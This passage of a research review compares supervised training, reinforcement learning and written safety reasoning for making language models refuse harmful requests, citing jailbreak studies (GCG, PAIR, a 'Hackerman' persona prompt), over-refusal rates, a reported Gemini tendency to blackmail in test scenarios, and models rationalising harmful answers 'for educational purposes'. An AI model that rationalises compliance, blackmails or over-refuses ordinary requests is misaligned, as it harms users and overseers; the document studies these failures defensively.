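| RL on STAR-1 requests | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL came out ahead everywhere, but the choice of SFT dataset mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. On AIR-Bench, RL beat SFT on STAR-1 by 0.07 for both models, while the best and worst SFT datasets differed by 0.34 for one model and 0.22 for the other. Had Jia and colleagues tried only SafeChain, they would have found SFT useless for one model and harmful for the other. (They trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, on STAR-1 but only one on the larger datasets, because longer training on those damaged the models' general reasoning.)

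RL did slightly better without STAR-1's policy-based reasoning and answers, so a model doesn't need to imitate such reasoning to make gains of this size on these tests. The RL-trained model may still have learned safety norms indirectly, since a model of human preferences has presumably learned that people dislike answers that help with crimes.

The tests could also overstate the benefit of RL. A preference model supplied the reward and another preference model scored AttaQ, so both may give higher scores to the same features of an answer. AIR-Bench avoids that problem but gives credit for any refusal, and Jia and colleagues do not report testing for over-refusal.

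RL on only harmful requests can cause over-refusal. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, using a reward for harmlessness. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the responses became much shorter and the model started refusing harmless requests too. Mixing in harmless requests, with a separate reward for helpfulness, prevented this. So did using a general preference model to reward answers to harmful requests. This second method is closer to what Jia and colleagues did, and may have protected their models from over-refusal.

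### Comparing the training method with the reasoning

Kim and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of SFT and RL, because they varied the reasoning as well. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 requests, in five mixtures of harmful and harmless. One arm used RL with reasoning, another used RL without it, and a third used SFT with reasoning. None of them used a written policy. In RL the model made eight attempts per request, so the SFT arm trained on eight DeepSeek-R1 outputs per request to match.

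The experiment tested safety with four jailbreak methods on the 400 harmful behaviours in the HarmBench benchmark, and over-refusal with XSTest. RL with reasoning gave the best trade-off between the two, followed by RL without reasoning and then SFT with reasoning. Switching from SFT to RL therefore helped a reasoning model more than adding reasoning helped an RL-trained model. No arm used SFT without reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning matters more under RL than under SFT.

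The order of the lower two arms depended on the attack. RL without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning under PAIR, which rewrites the request, but less safe under GCG, which uses the model's internals to find a string of text that triggers a harmful output.

Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for this reversal. Against reasoning models, they aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning, because aiming at the final answer took too much computation. Sometimes the attack made the model write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, but the model then wrote a safe final answer. In a model without reasoning, the harmful answer would have been the final answer. Some of the benefit of reasoning under GCG may therefore come from having extra text between the attack and the final answer, whatever that text contains.

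When the models completed their reasoning in the normal format, the RL model was clearly better than the SFT model, resisting 93% of GCG attacks and 94% of PAIR attacks, against 83% and 73%. These comparisons are not quite like-for-like, because under GCG only 69% of the RL model's responses had the normal format, compared with 92% of the SFT model's.

### What RL adds after supervised training

Kim and colleagues found that heavier SFT can make RL work less well. They compared their usual light SFT (three epochs at a low learning rate) with a heavier version (six epochs at about three times the rate). The heavier version taught the model stronger safety reasoning, but RL then achieved a worse trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The model's outputs had become too similar, so RL had fewer alternatives to select from. This is a limit on OpenAI's idea of a strong prior, which suggests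 that more SFT should make RL work better. The result of a stage ablation therefore depends on how heavily the researchers trained the model in each stage, and the best supervised-only model may be a poor starting point for RL.

Pathmanathan and Huang's April 2026 study is closer to OpenAI's method because its teachers had policy text in their prompts. RL with Llama Guard as the reward did not remove the differences between students of different teachers, or the students' inconsistency. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many requests that had received an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time.

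They used this inconsistency to improve safety without further training. Their method generates eight responses and picks the one whose internal representation is least like the original student's:

$$r^* = \arg\min_{r_i} \frac{h_{\text{trained}}(r_i) \cdot h_{\text{original}}(r_i)}{\|h_{\text{trained}}(r_i)\|\,\|h_{\text{original}}(r_i)\|}$$

Here $h(r_i)$ is the activation vector from one middle layer at the last token of response $r_i$, with the request placed before the response. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors.

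| Benchmark | Relative cut in ASR after SFT | Relative cut in ASR after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | 28% | 22% |
| WildJailbreak | 31% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | 35% | 48% |

On two of the three benchmarks, picking among the students' responses cut the attack success rate by a larger percentage after RL than before it. It should have helped much less if RL had taught the students to apply the policy reliably. The absolute gains could still have shrunk, because a 35% cut removes 7 points from an attack success rate of 20% but only 3.5 points from one of 10%. The same selection method hardly helped models with ordinary instruction training, so Pathmanathan and Huang suspect that the students' inconsistency in applying the policy is a by-product of teaching a model to reason.

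There is some evidence that RL changes the reasoning itself, as OpenAI's word "refines" implies. Jia and colleagues measured how uncertain their models were at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought may change direction. The measure was the entropy of the next token,

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$ at position $t$. It is zero when the model is certain. All the models read the same reasoning, written by the original model.

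| Model | Entropy on harmful requests | Entropy on competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| After SFT | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| After RL | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that RL suppresses unsafe exploration and leaves useful exploration in mathematics mostly intact. The mathematics scores fit this reasonably well, though the RL version of Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower than the original on a test of graduate-level science (58.3% against 59.5%). But low entropy on harmful requests could equally mean that refusal is already determined before the model reasons, and that the reasoning has little effect on the answer.

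Guard models, which label other models' inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe, provide a more direct test. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares a guard trained by SFT with one that also had RL, and has each write its explanation either before or after the label. Without RL, the explanations did not consistently support correct labels and may have distracted from them. After RL, they matched the correct labels better. SFT apparently taught the guard to write explanations but not to use them.

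RL can still have little effect on overall accuracy. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a guard to select and apply written policies. SFT raised the guard's F1 score for detecting unsafe behaviour from 58.5 to 87.0, and RL added only 1.2 points. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On one of the six benchmarks, RL lowered the score from 72.2 to 62.8. Guards only have to classify, so these results may not carry over to assistants, which must also write a suitable answer.

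### Gemini without RL

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports the most surprising result of these comparisons, from the largest models. An interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and applied SFT with Gemini's usual data. The team then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through RL and any other later stages.

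The tests covered unsafe answers, over-refusal, alignment dilemmas, awareness of being evaluated, and cheating on a programming task. Automated graders also looked for problem behaviours in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on all of these. The team had not expected this result and warns that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

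The experiment shows only that RL added little to safety after SFT, which leaves open how much RL would do alone. Suppose that SFT alone cut the rate of unsafe answers from 60% to 10%, and that RL alone would have done the same. Removing RL from the finished model would then change nothing, despite RL being as effective as SFT. A reinforcement-only version of Gemini would show the effect of RL alone, but the team did not train one.

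One commenter on the post suggested a less flattering explanation, that Google's safety RL is weak. Others asked how the models behaved before SFT, and whether "SFT" included training on answers that a model had written with a system prompt. The last question matters most here because, if the data included such answers and the prompts contained safety rules, the SFT-only models had already been trained by context distillation of a policy.

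A follow-up experiment by Google DeepMind suggests that the content of the SFT data matters even more. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. The model kept two of Gemini's odd traits, a tendency to blackmail in test scenarios and confusion about documents dated 2026, when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but lost both when they came from Olmo's own data. A third trait, expressing negative emotion, became less common with the new prompts whichever model wrote the answers.

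SFT can therefore pass on traits that the teacher model acquired in other ways, including through RL. Earlier Gemini models probably wrote part of Gemini's SFT data. If so, an "SFT-only" Gemini still inherits some effects of RL indirectly.

### Why the findings differ

RL looks better than SFT in experiments by Jia and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, but it looks almost irrelevant in Google DeepMind's. These results are compatible because the researchers compared different things.

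| Study | SFT data | RL reward | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model's own policy-based reasoning | Judge with access to the policy | Contribution of each stage |
| Jia and colleagues | Three sets of safety reasoning, including STAR-1 | General preference model | SFT or RL |
| Kim and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with no policy | Moderation scores for harmful requests, preference model for harmless ones | More SFT or RL, after light SFT |
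| Pathmanathan and Huang | Seven teachers' policy-based reasoning | Llama Guard | SFT alone or SFT and RL |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's production mixture | Gemini's production RL | SFT alone or all stages |

The SFT data is probably the biggest difference. Google's mixture trains a pretrained model to be an assistant and presumably covers far more behaviours than a thousand refusals, so it would leave less for RL to fix. The models in the academic experiments had already had instruction or reasoning training, so their SFT arms measure the effect of a small extra dataset.

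Who wrote the training text also matters. Jia et al. and Kim et al. both compared SFT on another model's writing with RL on the model's own outputs, so RL's advantage could come from training on those outputs (on-policy training) as much as from the reward. Jia et al. found signs of this when SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of the DeepSeek-derived model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score but ended with a lower one. The DeepSeek-derived model also assigned STAR-1's text a higher probability than Granite did, presumably because DeepSeek-R1 had written it. SFT on the model's own filtered outputs would be a fairer comparison with RL.

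The rewards also differ in what they cover. OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the judge during RL, and Kim and colleagues score only the answer, but Jia and colleagues apply the reward to the reasoning and answer together. Their RL can therefore train the reasoning directly, whereas OpenAI's method uses SFT for that. Llama Guard's reward is narrower still, because it should rate a curt refusal and a compassionate one with a helpline as equally safe. A student can't learn the difference from that reward, even if the policy in the teacher's prompt calls for the helpline.

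RL might matter more for some behaviours than others. For example, SFT could be enough for ordinary refusals while RL helps against determined attackers. Jia and colleagues used no targeted jailbreaks, while Kim and colleagues optimised most of their attacks against the model under test. Google DeepMind's tests included cheating and alignment dilemmas, which a model can't handle just by refusing harmful requests.

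### A judge that cannot see the policy

None of the later studies separates the effect of RL from the effect of giving the reward model a policy to read. Jia and colleagues come closest because they trained with RL alone and a reward model that had no policy, but they had no matching arm in which the reward model could read one.

The missing experiment would compare two reinforcement-only arms with the same starting model, requests and judge. In one arm, the judge's prompt contains the policy. In the other, it contains a general instruction to rate safety and helpfulness, padded with unrelated text to the same length. The judge doesn't see the chain of thought in either arm. Both models practise reasoning equally often, so the difference between them measures how much the policy adds through the judge's scores.

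The starting model in the invented example has an ASR of 60%. Suppose RL lowers it to 22% with the policy-blind judge and 18% with the policy-aware one. RL without the policy would account for 38 points of the drop and the policy for 4. With 313 test prompts per arm, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be about 3.2 points, so the experiment could easily miss it. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,600 prompts per arm, before allowing for variation between training runs.

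Attack success rate may also be a poor measure here, because any competent judge would penalize an explanation of how to steal banking details, with or without a policy. The two judges' scores are more likely to differ on rules that are hard to guess, such as when to suggest a helpline or how much detail to allow in a historical account of a crime. A good test set would include many requests where such rules apply and score whether the answers follow them.

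The policy-blind judge is a language model, and its own training has given it safety standards that may resemble the developer's rules. If the two models were equally safe, that would therefore show only that the written policy added little to what the judge had already learned. Repeating the experiment with a judge that had no safety training would help distinguish a redundant policy from a useless one, although such a judge might also be worse at applying the policy when given it.

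## What happens when the reasoning is removed from the training examples?

The most direct way to find out what safety reasoning contributes is to delete it from the SFT examples and train again. At least four studies did this in 2025 and 2026. Most of their models were less safe without the reasoning, but several were not, and the kind of reasoning mattered at least as much as whether it was included.

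### Six versions of one training set

Zhang and colleagues ran the widest comparison in May 2025. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates to get 4,000 training prompts. For each arm of the comparison, they generated responses to every prompt, used a classifier called ReasoningShield to discard the unsafe ones, and drew 1,000 at random from the rest. Every arm also included the same 100 harmless requests, with reasoning and answers generated by DeepSeek-R1.

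| Arm | Who wrote the refusals | Instruction to the writer | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | DeepSeek-R1 | None | 566 |
| RealSafe | DeepSeek-R1 | Look out for legal and ethical risks while thinking; refuse if they are clear | 435 |
| Improved | DeepSeek-R1 | Assess the risks first; if the request breaks the rules, refuse at once, even if it is framed as fiction, and begin with "Sorry" | 397 |
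| Short | GPT-4o | Consider safety in a short, precise chain of thought | 155 |
| Template | GPT-4o | Check the request against eight categories of harm, one at a time | 176 |
| No reasoning | Fixed text | An empty reasoning block and a one-sentence refusal | 17 |

None of the instructions contains a detailed policy, though the eight category names in the template arm come closest. Comparing these arms therefore mostly tests different kinds of reasoning without policy text.

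Zhang and colleagues trained four models. One was Qwen3-14B, and the other three, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, were existing models that DeepSeek had further trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They tested each model on 50 harmful questions in three forms: the plain question, a persuasive rewording, and the PAIR attack. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average ASR over the three forms, and the second is the average score on two mathematics tests and one coding test. The last column shows over-refusal averaged across the four models.

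| Arm | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.3 / 58.4 | 60.0 / 47.2 | 60.0 / 80.0 | 52.0 / 73.5 | 2.0 |
| Default | 38.0 / 58.8 | 36.0 / 45.1 | 58.0 / 79.1 | 31.3 / 73.0 | 1.9 |
| RealSafe | 14.7 / 58.6 | 10.7 / 46.3 | 13.3 / 80.0 | 7.3 / 75.6 | 5.5 |
| Improved | 6.7 / 58.9 | 6.0 / 41.9 | 6.7 / 76.6 | 3.3 / 73.4 | 7.5 |
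| Short | 7.3 / 59.7 | 6.0 / 42.8 | 12.7 / 77.0 | 1.3 / 75.3 | 6.9 |
| Template | 4.0 / 57.4 | 7.3 / 45.3 | 2.7 / 79.0 | 2.7 / 74.8 | 9.4 |
| No reasoning | 63.3 / 58.4 | 34.7 / 44.3 | 1.3 / 66.8 | 26.7 / 54.4 | 4.8 |

Fixed refusals left the 7B model as vulnerable as before but made Qwen3-14B almost immune. Template reasoning worked on both. The measured effect of reasoning therefore depends heavily on which two arms are compared. On the 7B model, template reasoning beat fixed refusals by 59 points and default reasoning beat them by 25. On Qwen3-14B, template reasoning was about a point worse than fixed refusals, and default reasoning was 57 points worse. If Zhang and colleagues had compared only default reasoning with fixed refusals, reasoning would have appeared to make no difference or do harm on three of the four models.

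Among the better arms, the length of the reasoning mattered little. Improved reasoning is more than twice as long as short or template reasoning, but its attack success rate was similar. Zhang and colleagues compared the three on a request for instructions to make a poison. In each case, the model identifies the request, checks it against some standard and refuses. In the longer version, it also considers whether the user is just curious or playful, but this doesn't change its decision.

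The arms also differ in which model wrote their training examples, and this could account for gaps of several points. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short reasoning instead of GPT-4o, the 7B model's ASR was 14.7% rather than 7.3%. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of DeepSeek-R1 raised the improved arm's ASR from 6.7% to 14.7% but lowered the default arm's from 38.0% to 30.0%. So the ranking of the three best arms isn't reliable, but their large advantage over the default arm probably is.

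### Weak vacillation

The poor results of the default arm are surprising because ReasoningShield had judged every one of its examples safe. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the reasoning itself and found five risky patterns:

- The reasoning never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It recognises the harm but considers complying anyway (strong vacillation).
- It rejects the harmful core of the request but considers going along with the harmless-looking parts (weak vacillation).
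- It gives away useful harmful details while discussing the request.
- It concludes one thing and the answer does another.

In one example of weak vacillation, a jailbreak asks how to hire a hitman and demands two replies, one from a cautious assistant and one from a reckless character called Hackerman. DeepSeek-R1 decides not to give real instructions, then works out how to write both replies in character. Nothing in this is dangerous, so a safety filter would not remove it. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 label the examples and found that filtering reduced most of the other patterns, while the share with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%.

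To test whether this mattered, they trained the 7B model on three sets of 250 examples. The model trained on ordinary filtered examples had an ASR of 45%. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation did not improve it. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered the ASR to 21%. Even if each figure rests on only 50 responses, the 24-point drop is more than two standard errors.

This is probably because the examples teach partial compliance. DeepSeek-R1 can play Hackerman and reliably leave out the dangerous part, but a much smaller model that learns to play along may not leave it out as reliably.

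However, this test doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. When the reasoning plans a reply in character, the answer is usually in character too, so dropping the example removes a risky kind of answer along with the hesitation. It probably also changes the mix of prompts, because templates that demand a persona are more likely to produce weak, hesitant reasoning. A cleaner test would keep the same prompts, give every example the same plain refusal, and vary only whether the hesitation comes before it.

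Results from the January 2026 ThinkSafe study by Lee and colleagues fit this account. They had models write their own safety examples after an instruction stating that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. With Qwen3-0.6B, they also tried asking the model to evaluate the request's risks or examine its harmful intent before refusing. Both alternatives produced noticeably less safe models than the original instruction, so more deliberation in the examples did not help, at least for a model this small.

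They also had the models respond normally and kept only the safe responses, much like Zhang and colleagues' default arm. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 21.3 on a combined measure of harmful answers and over-refusal (lower is better), compared with 19.6 before training and 4.5 with the blunt instruction. Their filter kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe. If a model responds safely to a prompt with probability $\alpha$, the filter keeps that prompt with probability $\alpha^5$, so a prompt the model handles safely 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of being kept. The filter therefore mostly keeps prompts that the model already handles well, and the model can learn little from them.

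The effect of training with reasoning therefore depends on what the reasoning teaches. If an ablation shows no benefit from safety reasoning, the reasoning may have taught the wrong thing, and a researcher can't rule this out by checking that each example is safe.

### What the fixed refusals taught

The no-reasoning arm needs as much scrutiny as the default arm, because its results range from useless to nearly perfect. Models that complied with more plain harmful questions before training had higher average ASRs after training on fixed refusals. Qwen3-14B complied with 4% of the questions before training and had an average ASR of 1.3% afterward. The corresponding figures were 36% and 26.7% for the 32B model, 46% and 34.7% for the 8B model, and 60% and 63.3% for the 7B model.

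Training on fixed refusals may thus extend an ability that a model already has. Qwen3-14B could already recognise undisguised harmful questions, and the training perhaps taught it to respond to disguised ones in the same way. The 7B model had much less of this ability to begin with. The pattern suggests that reasoning in the examples matters most when the starting model is poor at recognising harm, though four models of different sizes and families are weak evidence for this.

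Another possible explanation for the 7B result is that the refusals contain so little text. The 1,000 refusals average 17 tokens each, or 17,000 in total, while the 100 harmless examples average about 1,430 tokens, or roughly 143,000 in total. If the loss gave every token in a batch equal weight, as is common, only about a tenth of it came from refusals. In the improved arm, safety examples supply nearly three quarters of the text. Zhang and colleagues also used the learning rate that worked best, among those they tried, for the reasoning arms on this 7B model, and another rate might have suited the fixed refusals better. Neither point can fully explain the result, because Qwen3-14B learned a great deal from the same refusals.

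Training without the reasoning made the 7B model more likely to refuse harmless requests, with over-refusal rising from 0.8% to 10.0%, but no less likely to comply with harmful ones. Over-refusal could be worse on requests from other sources, since the 100 harmless training requests and the 150 test requests all come from XSTest.

### Models that still reason

Models trained on empty reasoning blocks still reason sometimes. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model from the no-reasoning arm leaves its reasoning empty and refuses when it recognises harm, but may reason at length and then comply when it misses the harm. In their example of a failure, the model plans a guide to psychological manipulation for a fictional character, and its reasoning shows no concern about the harm.

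In effect, the model decides whether to refuse before it starts reasoning, and it reasons only about requests it doesn't refuse. The comparison is therefore between a no-reasoning arm that refuses immediately and other arms that refuse after writing about the request. When a jailbreak succeeds against the no-reasoning arm, the model may well have reasoned first, but in the way it did before this training, because it had no training examples of reasoning about harmful requests. A high ASR in this arm therefore can't show that a model without reasoning is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with one success and one failure but don't count how often it occurs, so its share of the failures is unknown.

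The same check could explain the loss of ability if it sometimes stops the model from reasoning about ordinary problems. Qwen3-14B solved 106 of the 166 coding problems (63.9%) before training and 43 (25.9%) afterwards, while its mathematics scores hardly changed. The 32B model had a large loss in mathematics and none in coding. Twist and colleagues' models lost their reasoning in a similarly uneven way, but only a count of empty reasoning blocks on each test could confirm that this happened here.

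In the other arms too, models sometimes gave harmful answers after reasoning. In one failure from the improved arm, the model concludes that it must refuse and writes an apology, but then gives a guide to fraud. In one from the template arm, the model works through the categories, accepts the user's claim of an educational purpose, and describes how to break into a company's network. Better reasoning examples could fix the bad reasoning in the second case, but they might not help in the first, where the model reached the right conclusion and didn't follow it.

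### Deleting the reasoning and keeping the answers

Zhang and colleagues changed the final answers as well as the reasoning, and they sampled the prompts for each arm separately. Two independent samples of 1,000 from 4,000 prompts would have only about 250 prompts in common, although nearly all of the 200 underlying questions would appear in both. Two other studies avoid these problems by building one set of examples and deleting only the reasoning.

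In *FuSaR* (now titled *RAJ-PGA*), Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from reasoning in which a model works towards a harmful answer. They had a language model replace dangerous substances and targets with general terms, quantities with vague phrases, and procedures with outlines. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large instruction-trained model, wrote the refusals that follow this reasoning. The researchers trained five R1-distilled models on the resulting 1,025 examples, then tested them on 520 harmful prompts and on rewritten versions that added concrete, innocent-looking detail. Each cell gives the ASR in percent for the original and the rewritten prompts.

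| Model | Untrained | Answers only | Reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 66.2 / 68.5 | 44.0 / 60.4 | 11.5 / 20.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.8 / 56.2 | 18.3 / 43.3 | 1.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 8B | 21.9 / 38.7 | 4.0 / 13.3 | 0.6 / 15.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 16.2 / 42.1 | 14.0 / 41.3 | 0.2 / 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 11.3 / 32.5 | 17.3 / 47.9 | 0.2 / 14.8 |

With prompts and answers held constant, including the reasoning made a large difference to all four Qwen-based models. The Llama model was an exception on the rewritten prompts, where training on answers alone did slightly better, though the 2-point gap is only about one standard error. The 32B model did worse after training on refusals alone than with no training. Its 15-point rise on rewritten prompts is far too large to be sampling error, but a second training run would show whether the rise was specific to that run.

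These models also still reasoned before answering. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning for harm separately from the answer. After answers-only training, the 32B model's reasoning was harmful for 39% of the original prompts, down only slightly from 44% before training. This suggests a mismatch between training and use. The model learned to refuse immediately after a request, but in use it first writes a chain of thought, which the training examples left out, and it may work out most of a harmful answer there before it has a chance to refuse. The Llama model fits this explanation. Answers-only training cut its harmful reasoning from 60% to 12%, the lowest rate of the five models, and it also gave the fewest harmful answers.

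It is less clear whether the benefit came from *safety* reasoning. The blurred text keeps the logic of the original reasoning, which works on the request, and the refusal comes only in the answer. Little in the recipe trains the models to consider whether to respond. They may have become safer because they learned to think in vague terms, or because they practised refusing after a chain of thought, whatever it contained. A comparison arm with neutral reasoning before the same refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

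Leaving out the reasoning did little damage to general ability here. The 32B model answered 98% of easy science questions correctly before and after answers-only training. Chen and colleagues also tested DirectRefusal, in which the reasoning for every harmful request is a single sentence resolving not to answer. DirectRefusal cut the ASR to almost zero in four of the five models, but the 32B model's accuracy on the same science questions fell to 62%. They note that models trained this way often gave no response at all, which counts as safe. Training a model to cut its reasoning short seems to do more damage than giving it no examples of reasoning.

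Lee and colleagues also deleted the reasoning from refusals and kept the answers. Their combined measure averages the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of over-refusal on XSTest, so lower is better. The R1-distilled 7B model scored 43.7 before training, 29.5 after training with reasoning and 44.4 after training without it, so deleting the reasoning eliminated the gain. The 8B model kept about a quarter of its gain, scoring 39.1 before training, 19.1 with reasoning and 33.7 without it. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved more without reasoning, scoring 48.2 before training, 29.6 with reasoning and 27.0 without it.

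A combined score can hide a trade-off. In the paper's own test on the 7B model, DirectRefusal lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 57.9% to 45.4% but raised over-refusal from 1.2% to 43.6%, and the combined score barely changed. The model trained without reasoning had a combined score of 44.4, which could also mean that it gave fewer harmful answers but refused far more harmless requests. Separate figures for the two rates would show whether reasoning reduces harmful answers here or mainly prevents over-refusal.

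Removing the reasoning from the refusals also reduced general ability, most of all in Qwen3-4B, whose average on four reasoning tests fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. Part of the drop may come from training the model to reason only about harmless requests. A comparison run with no reasoning in any example would show how much.

### Starting from models without assistant training

All of these experiments used models that already reasoned, so deleting the reasoning from the training examples could disrupt existing behavior. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning three base models, which have had no assistant training. They trained each model on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts, once with answers alone and once with reasoning before the answers. The data came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which argues that models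 often reject harmful prompts without understanding why they are harmful.

The four designs hold different things constant:

| Study | Prompts | Final answers | Reasoning at test time in the arm trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Same pool, separate samples | Different | Yes, at least for some requests |
| Chen and colleagues | Same | Same | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Same | Same | Trained to reason about harmless requests only |
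| Nguyen and colleagues | Same | Not clearly the same | Neither trained nor measured |

GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the last study and may also have influenced the answers. Both arms used the same training settings. Nguyen and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR), as a percentage, on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests in varied ways, and 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which include role play and simple ciphers.

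| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Answers only | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| With reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Answers only | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| With reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Answers only | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
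| With reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |

Reasoning most consistently reduced over-refusal, which fell by 17 to 38 points. The measurement searches for refusal phrases and could miss refusals in unusual wording, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences. On StrongREJECT, reasoning cut the ASR by 28 points in Llama, 23 in Gemma and 3 in Qwen, where the ASR was already low. It helped little on WildJailbreak, improving Gemma's result by 6 points and making no clear difference in the other two models. Training with reasoning seems to have made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in familiar forms, but it did not stop most of the varied disguises that had worked before.

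Gemma also answered fewer knowledge questions correctly after training with reasoning than after answers-only training. In steering tests that left its general knowledge largely intact, it scored 40–44% with reasoning and 53–55% without. The other studies found the opposite pattern, in which leaving the reasoning out of refusals tended to harm ability. Those studies started from models that could already reason and whose scores depended on it.

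A third arm had no reasoning but used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It had a lower ASR than the reasoning arm on both benchmarks in every model, including 3.4% on WildJailbreak in Gemma. But it used a different set of prompts, with a much larger share about safety, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the data. The result still shows that an 8- or 9-billion-parameter model can resist many more of these jailbreaks without any reasoning in its training examples.

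### A different route to refusal inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to know how each kind of training changes the computation that produces a refusal. They ran 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through each model and, at every layer, subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a vector called the refusal direction. To compare layers and models, they scaled it as

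$$\hat{r}^{(l)} = \frac{r^{(l)}}{\mu^{(l)}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the refusal direction at layer $l$ and $\mu^{(l)}$ is the average length of the activation vectors there. A large value means that the layer separates harmful from harmless prompts strongly.

In all three models, answers-only training and preference optimisation produced directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation peaked in the middle layers after answers-only training but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning. Since the prompts were the same, adding reasoning to the examples evidently changed how the models process harmful requests, not just what they write.

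The refusal signal may be weaker in the reasoning models because of where it was measured. Researchers usually measure refusal directions at the end of the prompt, just before the model responds. A model trained on answers alone has to be ready to refuse by then, but a model trained to reason first can start by writing about the request and settle on a refusal later. If Nguyen and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt, we would expect a weaker signal in the reasoning models even if the eventual decision works in the same way. Repeating the measurement at the end of the reasoning would test this.

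They also copied activations between runs to find which components affect refusal. In Llama, the largest effect shifted from an attention head, which moves information between words, to a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. After training with reasoning, that block alone had an effect of 0.90 on their scale. So although the direction builds up more gradually across layers, refusal did not simply become more spread out.

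The reasoning and answers-only versions of Gemma also responded differently to artificial strengthening of the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the activations at the layers where it was strongest lowered the WildJailbreak ASR by up to 19 points in the reasoning model, compared with 8 in the answers-only model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning amplifies the push towards refusal. In Qwen, though, the answers-only model's ASR fell by 28 points, so models trained without reasoning can also respond strongly to steering.

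## Does the policy text add anything once the model reasons?

OpenAI describes deliberative alignment as the first method to teach a model the text of its safety specification directly. Ablations that delete the reasoning can't test whether that text matters, and most of them used little policy text. A better test keeps the reasoning but changes its subject. Researchers have had models reason about mathematics, detailed rules, brief rules with example cases, and a set of rules with one part removed. Policy text changes how these models behave, but more detail has not reliably made them harder to jailbreak. The clearest effect of policy text is on how often the models refuse harmless requests.

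### Reasoning about mathematics

Researchers can't train a model on safety reasoning without adding safety examples, but they can avoid this by training it on mathematical reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) did this with three base models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B. One arm trained on 20,480 problems with long chains of thought and worked solutions by Qwen3-32B, and the other trained on the same problems and solutions without the chains of thought.

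They then tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4.1 gave the answer a harmfulness score of 5. The attack success rate rose substantially in all three models after training with chains of thought, and much less after training without them. This suggests that learning to reason can by itself make a model less safe.

The base models often refused in one sentence. After the reasoning training, a model would typically begin with a warning, justify answering with a phrase such as "for educational purposes", and then give harmful details with caveats. An automatic search found such rationalising in 67.3% of responses after training with chains of thought, 31.0% after training without them, and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that long mathematical reasoning teaches a model to persist and look for ways round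 obstacles, including its own refusals. They also found that rationalising and ASR rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. The search is also more likely to find a suspicious phrase in a longer response.

The instruction-following scores are evidence against the simpler explanation that training made the models better at writing useful answers of every kind, including harmful ones. In all three models, the arm without chains of thought followed ordinary instructions better than the reasoning arm (71.7% against 68.9% for Qwen3-14B), yet its ASR rose less.

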